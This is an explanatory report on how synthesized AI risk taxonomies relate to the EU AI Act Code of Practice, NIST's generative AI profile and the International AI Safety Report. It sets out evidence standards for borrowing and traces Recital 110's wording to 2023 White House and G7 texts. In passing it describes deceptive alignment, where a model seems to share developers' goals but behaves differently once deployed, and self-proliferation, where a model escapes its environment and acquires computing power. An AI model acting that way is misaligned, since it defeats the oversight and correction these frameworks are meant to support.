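# How synthesized AI risk taxonomies entered the EU Code of Practice, the NIST generative AI profile and the International AI Safety Report

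## The taxonomies and the three policy documents

An AI risk taxonomy is a categorized list of harms that artificial intelligence might cause. Researchers, companies and governments have written dozens of them, most since 2020. A synthesized taxonomy is made by gathering all the risks from existing taxonomies and sorting them into a single set of categories.

Governments have also issued lists of AI risks. The EU included one in its 2025 Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued one for generative AI in 2024. A third is in the International AI Safety Report, in which more than 100 experts reviewed the scientific evidence at the request of a group of governments.

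These lists look alike, and all of them include cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Some categories in the official documents may have come from the researchers, but two lists can also match because both are based on a third or because both describe the same technology. A category that did come from the researchers may have created a legal duty or only added wording to a document.

### Why researchers merged the lists

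The clearest reason was confusion over names. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to the "jingle-jangle" fallacies in psychology, in which people use one name for different things or different names for one thing. Its example is privacy, which on some lists refers to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data and on others to freedom from government surveillance. A company that removes personal data from its training set has dealt only with the first, yet it could tick "privacy" on either list.

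The lists were also incomplete. Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks in the lists they had found into 24 kinds. Individual lists covered between 1 and 20 of these, and the average was 8. Risks from interactions between many AI systems appeared in 7% of the lists, and the welfare of AI systems appeared in 3%. A developer who relied on a typical list would therefore have missed about two thirds of the kinds of risk that other writers had named.

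The US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials to align rules across the Atlantic, had also called shared terminologies and taxonomies essential to making the two sides' approaches to AI risk work together. Slattery and colleagues quote that statement. They suggest that regulators could use their database to give content to vague statutory words such as "harm" and "risk", though this suggestion is not evidence that any government did so.

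### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The AI Risk Repository is a public database run by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team built it in three steps.

The team first searched an academic index and seven preprint servers in April 2024, followed citations forwards and backwards, and asked experts for suggestions. This gave 17,288 records. Software that learns from the reviewers' decisions ranked the records by likely relevance, and the team stopped screening after 7,945, when further screening was unlikely to find anything relevant. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts have since proposed another 122, and the team accepted 31. The team excluded lists about a single industry or type of risk, and anything not in English.

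Next they copied each risk from each document, keeping the original wording as far as possible. Finally they sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis, in which they tried to fit all the data into an existing taxonomy, changed the taxonomy where it failed, and repeated this until it fit. They did this twice, starting from a different taxonomy each time, to record both how a risk arises and what harm it does.

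The causal taxonomy records how a risk arises, under three headings:

- **Entity:** a human, an AI system, or something else (including interaction between the two).
- **Intent:** whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** before or after deployment.

Using a released chatbot to write malware is a human, intentional, post-deployment risk. In the existing lists, 42% of the risks are attributed to AI systems and 38% to humans, while 62% arise after deployment and only 13% before it.

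The domain taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of harm or hazard into seven domains and 24 subdomains. It is the taxonomy that resembles the lists in policy documents.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy through leaked or inferred information; security vulnerabilities of AI systems |
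| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
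| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

The MIT AI Risk Repository has more than doubled in size since it opened in August 2024. Its *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the first version held about 770 risk categories from 43 frameworks. Three further versions added 13, 9 and 9 frameworks, and the total is now 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. That figure counts entries, so a risk described in ten frameworks can appear ten times, which makes the total a better measure of how much people have written about AI risk than of how many risks there are.

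The Repository also takes in material from governments. The nine frameworks added in December 2025 include a discussion paper that the UK government wrote for its 2023 AI Safety Summit, so a match between the Repository and an official document can mean that the official text came first. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks into the same categories. They also did not record how likely or severe any risk is. A regulator can therefore use the table above to check for gaps, but not to justify regulating four of the 24 subdomains and leaving the other 20 alone, so any short official list has needed some further basis for choosing its risks.

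### A taxonomy made with the EU in mind

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) has a narrower scope. It classifies the large-scale, society-wide harms from AI that academics describe. Two of its eight authors, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and Peter Slattery of MIT, also worked on the Repository. The paper is dated 22 November 2024, eight months before the EU published its Code.

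The team searched three academic databases for AI together with phrases such as "systemic risk", "catastrophic risk" and "societal harm". The search found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts and settled their disagreements by discussion, which left 112 documents. After a closer check they kept 86. From these they drew up 13 categories of systemic risk:

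- control (AI acting against human interests), security, and warfare, which includes nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons;
- democracy, fundamental rights, discrimination, and information;
- economy, power (its concentration in few hands), and governance;
- environment, harms to non-humans, and irreversible change to society.

Their own table runs alphabetically, to avoid any suggestion of ranking.

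In addition to the categories, there are 50 sources of risk, meaning factors that cause or contribute to the harms. These vary in kind. "Winner-take-all dynamics" is an economic condition, while "deceptive alignment" is a property of a model that seems to share its developers' goals during development but behaves differently once deployed. "Algorithmic monoculture" describes a market in which so many institutions depend on the same few models that one flaw affects them all.

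Uuk and colleagues describe their taxonomy as a first version. They based the categories on a "rapid review" of the 86 documents, many of which had not been peer reviewed, and thorough coding was still under way. They took no position on whether any of the risks is plausible, so a category's presence in the taxonomy shows only that academics discuss it.

The paper adopts the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and takes some of its search terms from the Act's examples of such risk. Some resemblance between its categories and later EU documents is therefore to be expected, because both draw on the same law. The paper also notes that the Act envisages a taxonomy of systemic risks, and it presents its research as a contribution to that taxonomy. That was the aim, but other evidence is needed to establish that the people who wrote the Code used the paper.

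### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act is an EU regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies directly. One part covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Stricter rules apply to the most advanced of these models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

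Article 3 of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, gives a three-part definition of systemic risk at point 65. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which point 64 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that build on it.

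Read literally, the first part excludes many harms, because a harm that an old, weak model could cause just as easily is not specific to the most advanced capabilities, however serious it may be. The second part is very broad and lists things to protect without naming any particular danger. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory preamble, gives examples, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. Recitals help courts and companies interpret a regulation but impose no duties by themselves.

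The duties are in Article 55 of the EU AI Act. A provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
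- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

A taxonomy could matter for the second duty, because Article 55 does not list the risks that a provider has to assess. The legislators left that to codes of practice. Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, these codes are to cover the type and nature of the systemic risks, and Recital 116, in the European Commission's edition, adds that they should "help to establish a risk taxonomy". EU law thus provided for a list of risks before anyone had written it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but it left Article 55 unchanged, and its amendment to Article 56 concerns how the Commission assesses codes.

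According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only the few companies that fall under Article 55. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation.

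Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign is still bound by Article 55 and must use "alternative adequate means" to show the Commission that it complies. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories of the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed.

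Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, require measures against a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with technical talks with providers and use these powers as a fallback. It also reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. Those companies work from the Code's list of risks, which the AI Office also consults.

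### NIST's generative AI profile

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements and standards, and it does not regulate companies. Congress directed it in 2020 to produce a framework for managing AI risk. NIST released the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023, after 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations. The Framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "Map" means working out what could go wrong in a given setting, "Measure" means testing for it, and "Manage" means deciding what to do about it.

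The Framework is general because it is meant for any organisation and any kind of AI. A profile applies its four functions and their subdivisions to one technology, sector or situation. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), also known as NIST AI 600-1, does this for systems that generate text, images and other content. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for the profile. Eight NIST staff and guest researchers wrote it, and NIST approved it on 25 July 2024.

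The NIST profile consists mainly of a list of twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and a much longer set of suggested actions. For the list, NIST considered only risks with some empirical evidence at the time and set aside speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The actions mostly reflect the agenda of a public working group, which limited itself to governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing, and incident disclosure. A risk can therefore be on the list without much specific advice on how to address it.

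Organisations are not legally required to follow the profile, and political support for it has weakened. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the parent Framework. NIST says on its page for *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) that it is working on a revised version.

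### The International AI Safety Report

The third document is a shared review of the science of AI safety rather than guidance. It was commissioned by governments that met at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. An interim edition appeared in 2024 and a full one in 2025. The current edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired it. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content, as Bengio and colleagues explain in a short summary.

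The International AI Safety Report summarises evidence for policymakers and is not allowed to recommend policies. No government undertook to act on its findings, and no company has to follow them. The Report groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It uses "systemic risks" to mean broad social harms from the widespread use of AI, such as effects on jobs, which is not what the term means in the AI Act.

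The International AI Safety Report has the closest personal ties to the synthesized taxonomies of the three documents. Carina Prunkl, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Lucia Velasco, who wrote the systemic risk taxonomy with Uuk, also co-wrote the 2026 Report, as did Stephen Casper, a co-author of the Repository paper. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page, both the 2025 and 2026 editions cite its work. The Report was clearly written with knowledge of these taxonomies, but its chapters could still follow a different plan.

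Legislators adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and NIST approved its profile in July. The Repository opened in August, and Uuk and colleagues finished their paper in November, so neither taxonomy was public in time to shape the Act's definition of systemic risk or NIST's twelve risks. Only the Code and the later editions of the Report came late enough to borrow from either taxonomy.

The effect a borrowed category could have also differs by document. Article 55 already obliged the most advanced developers to assess systemic risks, so in the EU a list might narrow that duty, make it more specific, or restate it. The NIST profile and the Report cannot create duties, so their categories could not bind anyone unless they were written into a law, a court ruling or a contract. For each document, did adopting the categories change what anyone must do, or only the words people use to discuss it?

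## What counts as uptake, and what counts as a changed obligation

Answering that question requires establishing where each category came from and, separately, whether it changed anyone's duties. A category can have a well-documented origin but no legal effect, or bind a company even though nobody can trace its origin.

Uptake means that a category from an earlier source entered a policy document, and that a citation, copied wording or a drafting record shows it. This evidence is needed because AI risk lists are so similar that, if resemblance were enough, almost every official list would count as borrowed.

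### Evidence of borrowing

The table ranks five kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit citation | The drafters knew the source and credited it | The citation may support some other point |
| Copied wording | Text passed from one document to the other | Both may have copied a third document |
| Drafting records, such as submissions and successive drafts | The source reached the drafters before the category appeared | The drafters may already have chosen the category |
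| Shared authors | A drafter knew the source | People write different things in different roles |
| Resemblance | Both lists cover the same subject | The same technology or law can produce the same list |

Citations, copied wording and drafting records can establish uptake, but shared authors and resemblance, even together, only justify looking for stronger evidence. These kinds of evidence are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, though a distinctive sentence copied whole is better evidence than a citation attached to an unrelated statistic. In every case, the taxonomy must predate the text that supposedly drew on it, and a common source should not explain the match equally well.

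A match between a policy document and a risk list is stronger evidence of copying when the category is rare. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of the Repository's source documents mention each risk. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appear in 57% of them, and AI welfare and rights in 3%. Suppose that a drafter who copied a list would certainly include the item, while a drafter working alone would include it as often as those documents do. A match on cyberattacks is then about 1.8 times (1/0.57) as likely under copying as under independent work, and a match on AI welfare is about 33 times (1/0.03) as likely. These ratios are rough because regulators don't choose risks the way academics do, and even a ratio of 33 only favours copying from some list, without showing which one.

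Contributors' own claims of influence need checking against the text. A committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, announced in *Impact of ETPC Recommendations on the EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that several of its recommendations had entered the Code. Testing this would require comparing the committee's submission with the drafts of the Code from before and after it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative states that governments use its work to map the policy landscape and inform risk assessments. Even widespread use of this kind would not show that any of its categories had entered a law.

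### Two matches in the EU Code

Part of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) looks like the causal taxonomy of the Repository, which had opened three months earlier and sorts risks by entity, intent and timing. The drafters listed eight dimensions of the "nature" of systemic risks, including whether the risk is intentional and which actor drives it (a state, a group, an individual, an autonomous AI agent or nobody identifiable).

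The drafters cited neither the Repository nor any other research list in their taxonomy. In their opening statement, they credit "the evolving literature on AI Governance" and hundreds of participants but name no paper. The match is only partial, because six of the draft's eight dimensions, including how fast a risk materialises and whether anyone can see it happening, have no counterpart in the Repository's causal taxonomy. The draft also lacks the Repository's split between risks before and after deployment.

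Intent has an older common source in Recital 110 of the AI Act, which pairs intentional misuse with unintended problems of control and alignment. The draft uses the same pair, calling the second half "unintentional (including misalignment)". The taxonomy also clearly borrows from the recital elsewhere. Its list of factors that influence risk includes the "potential to remove guardrails", access to tools, novel and combined modalities, and "release and distribution strategies", all of which appear in Recital 110 in nearly the same words. The first draft therefore clearly borrows from the Act, but no borrowing from the Repository has been demonstrated.

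The phrase "non-human welfare" in the final Code is a harder case. Uuk and colleagues have a category for harms to non-humans, which covers large-scale harm to animals and the development of AI that can suffer, and few risk lists have anything like it. The dates are also consistent with uptake, because the phrase entered the Code after the paper was finished. In the first draft, the drafters suggested further things that systemic risks might damage, from public health to human agency, but non-humans were not among them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the Commission published that draft on 14 November 2024, eight days before the date on Uuk and colleagues' paper, and the next one on 19 December.

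But the drafters could have found it elsewhere. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) lists a 2023 article by Coghlan and Parker on AI's harms to animals among that December's additions. EU treaty law has recognised animals as sentient beings since 2009. Any participant could also have proposed the phrase. Participants commented on the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) through a dedicated survey, so comparing the drafts can show when wording changed but not who asked for the change. Influence from Uuk and colleagues is more plausible here than for a common category such as cyberattacks, but plausible influence is not enough to count as uptake.

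### A catalogue written for copying

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) tried to make uptake as easy as possible. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, they wrote passages that officials could paste directly into codes of practice and technical standards, mainly those for the EU AI Act. Each entry has a title and a dictionary-style description of either a source of risk or a way to manage one. A typical entry describes how the difficulty of filtering huge collections of web pages leaves training data open to poisoned, inaccurate or toxic material. The entries explain what a measure is but not when to use it, because that is the regulator's decision.

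Gipiškis and colleagues placed the catalogue in the public domain and allowed anyone to copy it with or without attribution. A missing citation is therefore almost no evidence that drafters didn't use the catalogue, since they could have copied it without citing it. Showing uncredited borrowing would require copied wording or drafting records.

No code or standard is known to contain the text. That is weak evidence of non-use, because European standards bodies keep ongoing projects confidential (ETUC, *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Comparison with one draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), became easier in May 2026, when the draft went out to the standards bodies' members for enquiry. The fit may be poor, however, because the catalogue is about general-purpose AI, whereas the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the harmonised standards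 in preparation as focused on high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates separately.

The catalogue's authors were at least close to the process. One of them, Koen Holtman, is a standards expert who in June 2025 helped update *Standard Setting*, a guide to how the EU writes AI standards (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2023). His expertise is evidence of an opportunity to influence the process. The documented reuse of the catalogue is by other researchers. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), part of the MIT team's work, merged it with NIST's generative AI profile and 11 other documents into a taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk.

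### Shared authors

Several people worked on more than one of these documents. Bengio, the Report's chair, also chaired one of the four working groups that wrote the Code. Two of the Code's vice-chairs, Daniel Privitera and Rishi Bommasani, had written the Report's interim edition with Bengio, so three of the Code's thirteen chairs and vice-chairs came from that team. Slattery worked on both research taxonomies, and Prunkl, who co-wrote the one on systemic risk, helped lead the 2026 Report.

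Overlap of this kind can rebut one objection, that the drafters had never heard of the research. For Bengio the evidence is direct, since Thompson, in *Global Perspective AI Incident Management*, quotes him praising the MIT Initiative for bringing "more rigor and transparency" to AI risk management. But someone can know and admire a taxonomy without ever using it, and one member of a group of thirteen cannot decide alone what the group adopts.

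Roles also matter, because Bengio's working group dealt with technical ways to reduce systemic risks, while a different group, with its own chair and vice-chairs, dealt with identifying and assessing them. The two documents that Bengio helped to lead use "systemic risk" in different senses, although this is the category that should have matched if a shared chair were enough to carry categories across.

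### Circular citation

Citation is the strongest evidence in the ranking, but it can be circular. In December 2024 the MIT AI Risk Repository added 13 documents, including the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report. Later editions of the Report cited the MIT team's work. A later edition could therefore cite the MIT team for a category that the Repository had taken from the interim edition.

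The Report's three main groups of risks were already in the interim edition. A reader who found them in the Repository's database and then saw MIT in the Report's references might credit MIT with a structure that Bengio's team had published first. A category counts as uptake from the Repository only if it is absent from the interim edition and the citation supports the category itself.

The same December update added NIST's generative AI profile, a Chinese government-backed safety framework and *AIR 2024* to the Repository. *AIR 2024* is a taxonomy of more than 300 risk categories that Zeng and colleagues compiled from US, EU and Chinese regulations and the policies of 16 AI developers. A new law can match the Repository because both draw on older laws.

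### Studies that code laws against the Repository

Several research teams have used the Repository's 24 subdomains as a checklist to label hundreds of official policy documents. Because the researchers added the labels after the documents were written, the labels don't show that the Repository influenced them.

The largest project is a collaboration between MIT and CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that keeps AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents. The most widely covered subdomains were governance failure, security vulnerabilities and lack of transparency, while AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort were the least covered.

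The project has since grown to more than 1,000 documents, most of them American. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* describes a systematic validation study as still under way. The initiative's *Risk Subdomain* page also notes that the model tends to label a document as covering a risk when the document only contains governance language, which would inflate the overlap.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, including Slattery, used these classifications in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) to study 684 US federal documents, including bills that never became law. They measured breadth, the share of documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of those mentions that come with clear governance measures, typically a paragraph or more.

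| Repository subdomain | Documents that mention it | Of these, documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities of AI systems | 332 | 73 (22%) |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 (40%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 (43%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 (26%) |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 (11%) |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | – |

No subdomain reached a depth of 50%. Hung and colleagues suggest that some documents may be "symbolic governance", meaning that they acknowledge a risk without turning it into enforceable terms. They add that length and detail alone can't show this, because a brief text may be deliberately flexible and AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI.

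Migineishvili and colleagues searched for official AI committees in all 50 US states, found 31, and analysed the 18 that had published reports. They recorded each explicit mention of a risk and matched it to one or more subdomains in the March 2025 version of the Repository. They then compared the share of reports that mentioned each risk with the share of the Repository's sources that did.

Similar shares of the state reports (61%) and the research sources (63%) mentioned unfair discrimination. Unequal performance across groups appeared in 50% of the state reports and 17% of the research sources. None of the reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, which appeared in 48% of the sources. For cyberattacks and weapons, the results table gives 16% of reports and the text gives 13%. Only the table's figure is possible with 18 reports, since three reports make 16.7% and two make 11.1%. Overall,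 the two distributions differed significantly (χ² = 40.04, p = 0.015). Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is lopsided, because the Repository's sources were selected for categorising risks and the committees had broader tasks.

Neither design can detect influence, because both include documents written before the Repository existed. The federal collection goes back to January 2020, and at least four of the 18 state reports came out in 2023 or earlier. Vermont's 2020 report could not have drawn on the Repository, yet any risk it mentions counts as a match, just as it would in a 2025 report. A study of influence would compare texts from before and after August 2024 and look for citations of the Repository or wording specific to it.

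Commercial mappings have the same limit. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, link their auditing company's categories to 18 outside frameworks. For example, leakage of personal data is an "exact match" to a Repository subdomain, a close match to part of NIST's profile and a narrow match to an article of the AI Act. These labels help an auditor who wants one test to serve several frameworks, but they only describe how closely the meanings match. The AI Act can't have drawn on the mapped version of the taxonomy, which is two years newer.

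### The removal test

Galdon Clavell and colleagues also write that a taxonomy nobody can put into practice "functions as a glossary". They are discussing auditing, but the law has a similar problem, because an official text can list a risk without requiring anyone to act on it.

A simple test is to strike the category from the text, leave everything else in force, and ask whether anyone's duties differ. An obligation here is something a party must do under law, or under a commitment that a regulator checks. There are four possible results:

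- No change. The category only described something, or another clause already required the same conduct.
- Changed advice. A recommendation disappears, but nobody was in breach for ignoring it.
- Changed commitment. Parties that signed up have one thing fewer to do, and the regulator has one thing fewer to check. Parties that never signed are unaffected.
- Changed legal duty. The law requires less of everyone it covers, whether or not they signed anything.

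Only a changed commitment that a regulator checks or a changed legal duty counts as a changed obligation.

The European Commission's first draft of the Code never bound anyone, but its wording is varied enough to try the test on. Under the draft, signatories "will treat" six listed types of risk as systemic, including cyber offence. Removing cyber offence from the list would have changed the commitment, because a signatory could then have argued that it was not a systemic risk for its model. The legal duty would have stayed the same, since Article 55 would still have required every provider to assess whatever risks met the Act's definition. The draft's preamble also states that a gap in the Code does not absolve providers of responsibility for systemic risks.

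Below the six types, the draft states that signatories "may" identify further risks, and lists large-scale privacy infringements among the examples to consider. Removing privacy from that sentence would have changed only advice, not an obligation. The dimensions of actor and intent had even less effect. Signatories were to "consider" them relevant and could refer to them when identifying risks, but deleting either dimension would have left every signatory with the same tasks. So even if the drafters had taken these two dimensions from the Repository, they would have added vocabulary without adding an obligation.

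A changed legal duty is harder to find, because the AI Act defines systemic risk broadly. If legislators deleted "public health" from the definition, most of those risks would still fall under "safety" or "society as a whole". A category affects legal duties most when a statute lists the risks a company must assess and has no such catch-all.

Harmonised standards fall between a code and a statute. The European Commission notes that, unlike codes of practice, they carry a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the legal requirements it covers. A risk category in such a standard would add a step for companies that want the presumption, but others could still prove compliance in another way. This is closest to a changed commitment, because the company chooses to follow the standard and an authority can check whether it did.

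Scoring systems that grade the strength of a rule come closer to this test than counts of mentions. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 governance instruments on 29 kinds of risk, from 0 (not addressed) through 1 (mentioned) and 2 (some provisions) to 3 (provisions with enforcement mechanisms). The average was 0.64. But a score describes how a text treats a risk, which may not match how obligations would change if a clause were removed. An enforceable clause on cyberattacks may add nothing if a general duty already covers them, and Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that it never names.

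## Where the EU's list of systemic risks came from

The EU's list draws on voluntary promises that seven AI companies made in July 2023 to the Biden administration, which published them in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having people deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it could do. This promise covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Testers were to pay particular attention to five things: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the use of tools, including control of physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. Much of this wording reached the EU's Code two years later, through the G7 and the AI Act.

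### From the White House to Recital 110

In the same document, the White House said it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". Three months later the G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the EU also takes part, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which is voluntary too. Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code "builds on existing commitments, like those made at the White House in July".

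The two texts also share wording outside their lists of risks, which supports this. Both ask companies to use "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" to reward outsiders who find flaws. Both also ask for an insider-threat programme "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", a phrase two committees would not arrive at independently.

The European Commission published the G7's text on 30 October 2023 as the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, several months before legislators adopted the EU AI Act. In Recital 110 of the Act, the legislators wrote that "international approaches" had identified risks that need attention. They didn't name the approaches, but readers can identify the sources from the wording.

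| Risk | July 2023 promises | October 2023 code | Recital 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" | Adds nuclear weapons and non-state actors; "design acquisition, or use" | "barriers to entry can be lowered"; "design acquisition, or use" |
| Cyberattacks | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | Same phrase | Same phrase |
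| Physical systems | "the capacity to control physical systems" | Adds "and interfere with critical infrastructure" | Same as the 2023 code |
| Self-replication | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | Adds "or training other models" | Same as the 2023 code |
| Discrimination | "bias and discrimination" | "harmful bias and discrimination" | Same as the 2023 code |
| Disinformation and privacy | Not on the list | "the facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy" | Same as the 2023 code |
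| Chain reactions | Not on the list | "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" | Same as the 2023 code |
| Misuse and loss of control | Not on the list | Not on the list | "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" |

The best evidence in the table that the EU's legislators copied the G7's text is a missing comma. The White House wrote "design, acquisition, or use". The G7's version dropped the comma after "design", which left the meaningless phrase "design acquisition", and the EU's legislators repeated it. A shared error like this is hard to explain except by copying. The legislators also made a mistake of their own. The G7 had written of "the ways in which systems can enable vulnerability discovery". The legislators made the clause passive and dropped the word "which", so the recital now refers to "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or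 operational use can be enabled".

The legislators left out the G7's reminder, found in both 2023 documents, that cyber capabilities can be useful for defence. They also dropped the mention of non-state actors.

The last row of the table has a different source, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. In this declaration, agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU warned of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Recital 110 contains this phrase word for word.

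The Declaration may also have influenced the Act's binding text. The governments at Bletchley described the "frontier" of AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Article 3(64) of the Act also uses "match or exceed the capabilities" to define high-impact capabilities. This match is shorter than the others, and both texts could have taken it from an earlier definition of frontier AI, but it matters more because the Code's drafters later used the Act's definition to decide which risks to keep.

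### The research behind the 2023 lists

The White House gave no sources for its five items. The most likely source is research on "dangerous capabilities" that AI companies and their outside collaborators were doing in the same year.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, set out the idea two months before the White House announcement. They proposed testing a general-purpose model for two things: whether it is able to cause extreme harm, and whether it has a propensity to do so. By extreme they meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine capabilities to test for:

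- cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, and persuasion and manipulation;
- deception, political strategy, and long-horizon planning;
- AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it), and self-proliferation.

Both lists include weapons and cyberattacks, but so do almost all such lists, so self-replication is a better clue. It was an unusual concern for a government in 2023, and it closely resembles what Shevlane and colleagues called self-proliferation, in which a model escapes its environment, earns money, buys computing power and runs other AI systems. The phrase the G7 added, "training other models", resembles another capability on the Shevlane list, AI development.

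Some of the same organisations were also involved. The 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which made the July promises. That month, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), with co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, discussed how to regulate the most capable models. It came out too late to be a source for the White House list, but it shows that the companies' staff were taking part in this discussion while the administration was dealing with their employers.

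Commentators at the time made the same connection. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, summarised the promises as red-teaming for "dangerous capabilities (bio, cyber, self-replication, and so on)". Withers (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, related the promises to an experiment in which a system built on GPT-4 planned chemical syntheses, some of them for weapons. When the G7 repeated the self-replication item, the Australian magazine Information Age pointed to the Alignment Research Center, which tests advanced models, in *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk*. Paul Christiano, a researcher at the center, co-wrote the paper by Shevlane and colleagues.

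None of this is proof. The wording differs throughout, and the list of nine capabilities includes neither the White House phrase about weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use" nor control of physical systems. Bias is on the White House list, but Shevlane and colleagues set it aside as something existing tests already measured. At most, the evidence suggests that this research influenced the officials and companies who wrote the 2023 list, and that they then added concerns from elsewhere.

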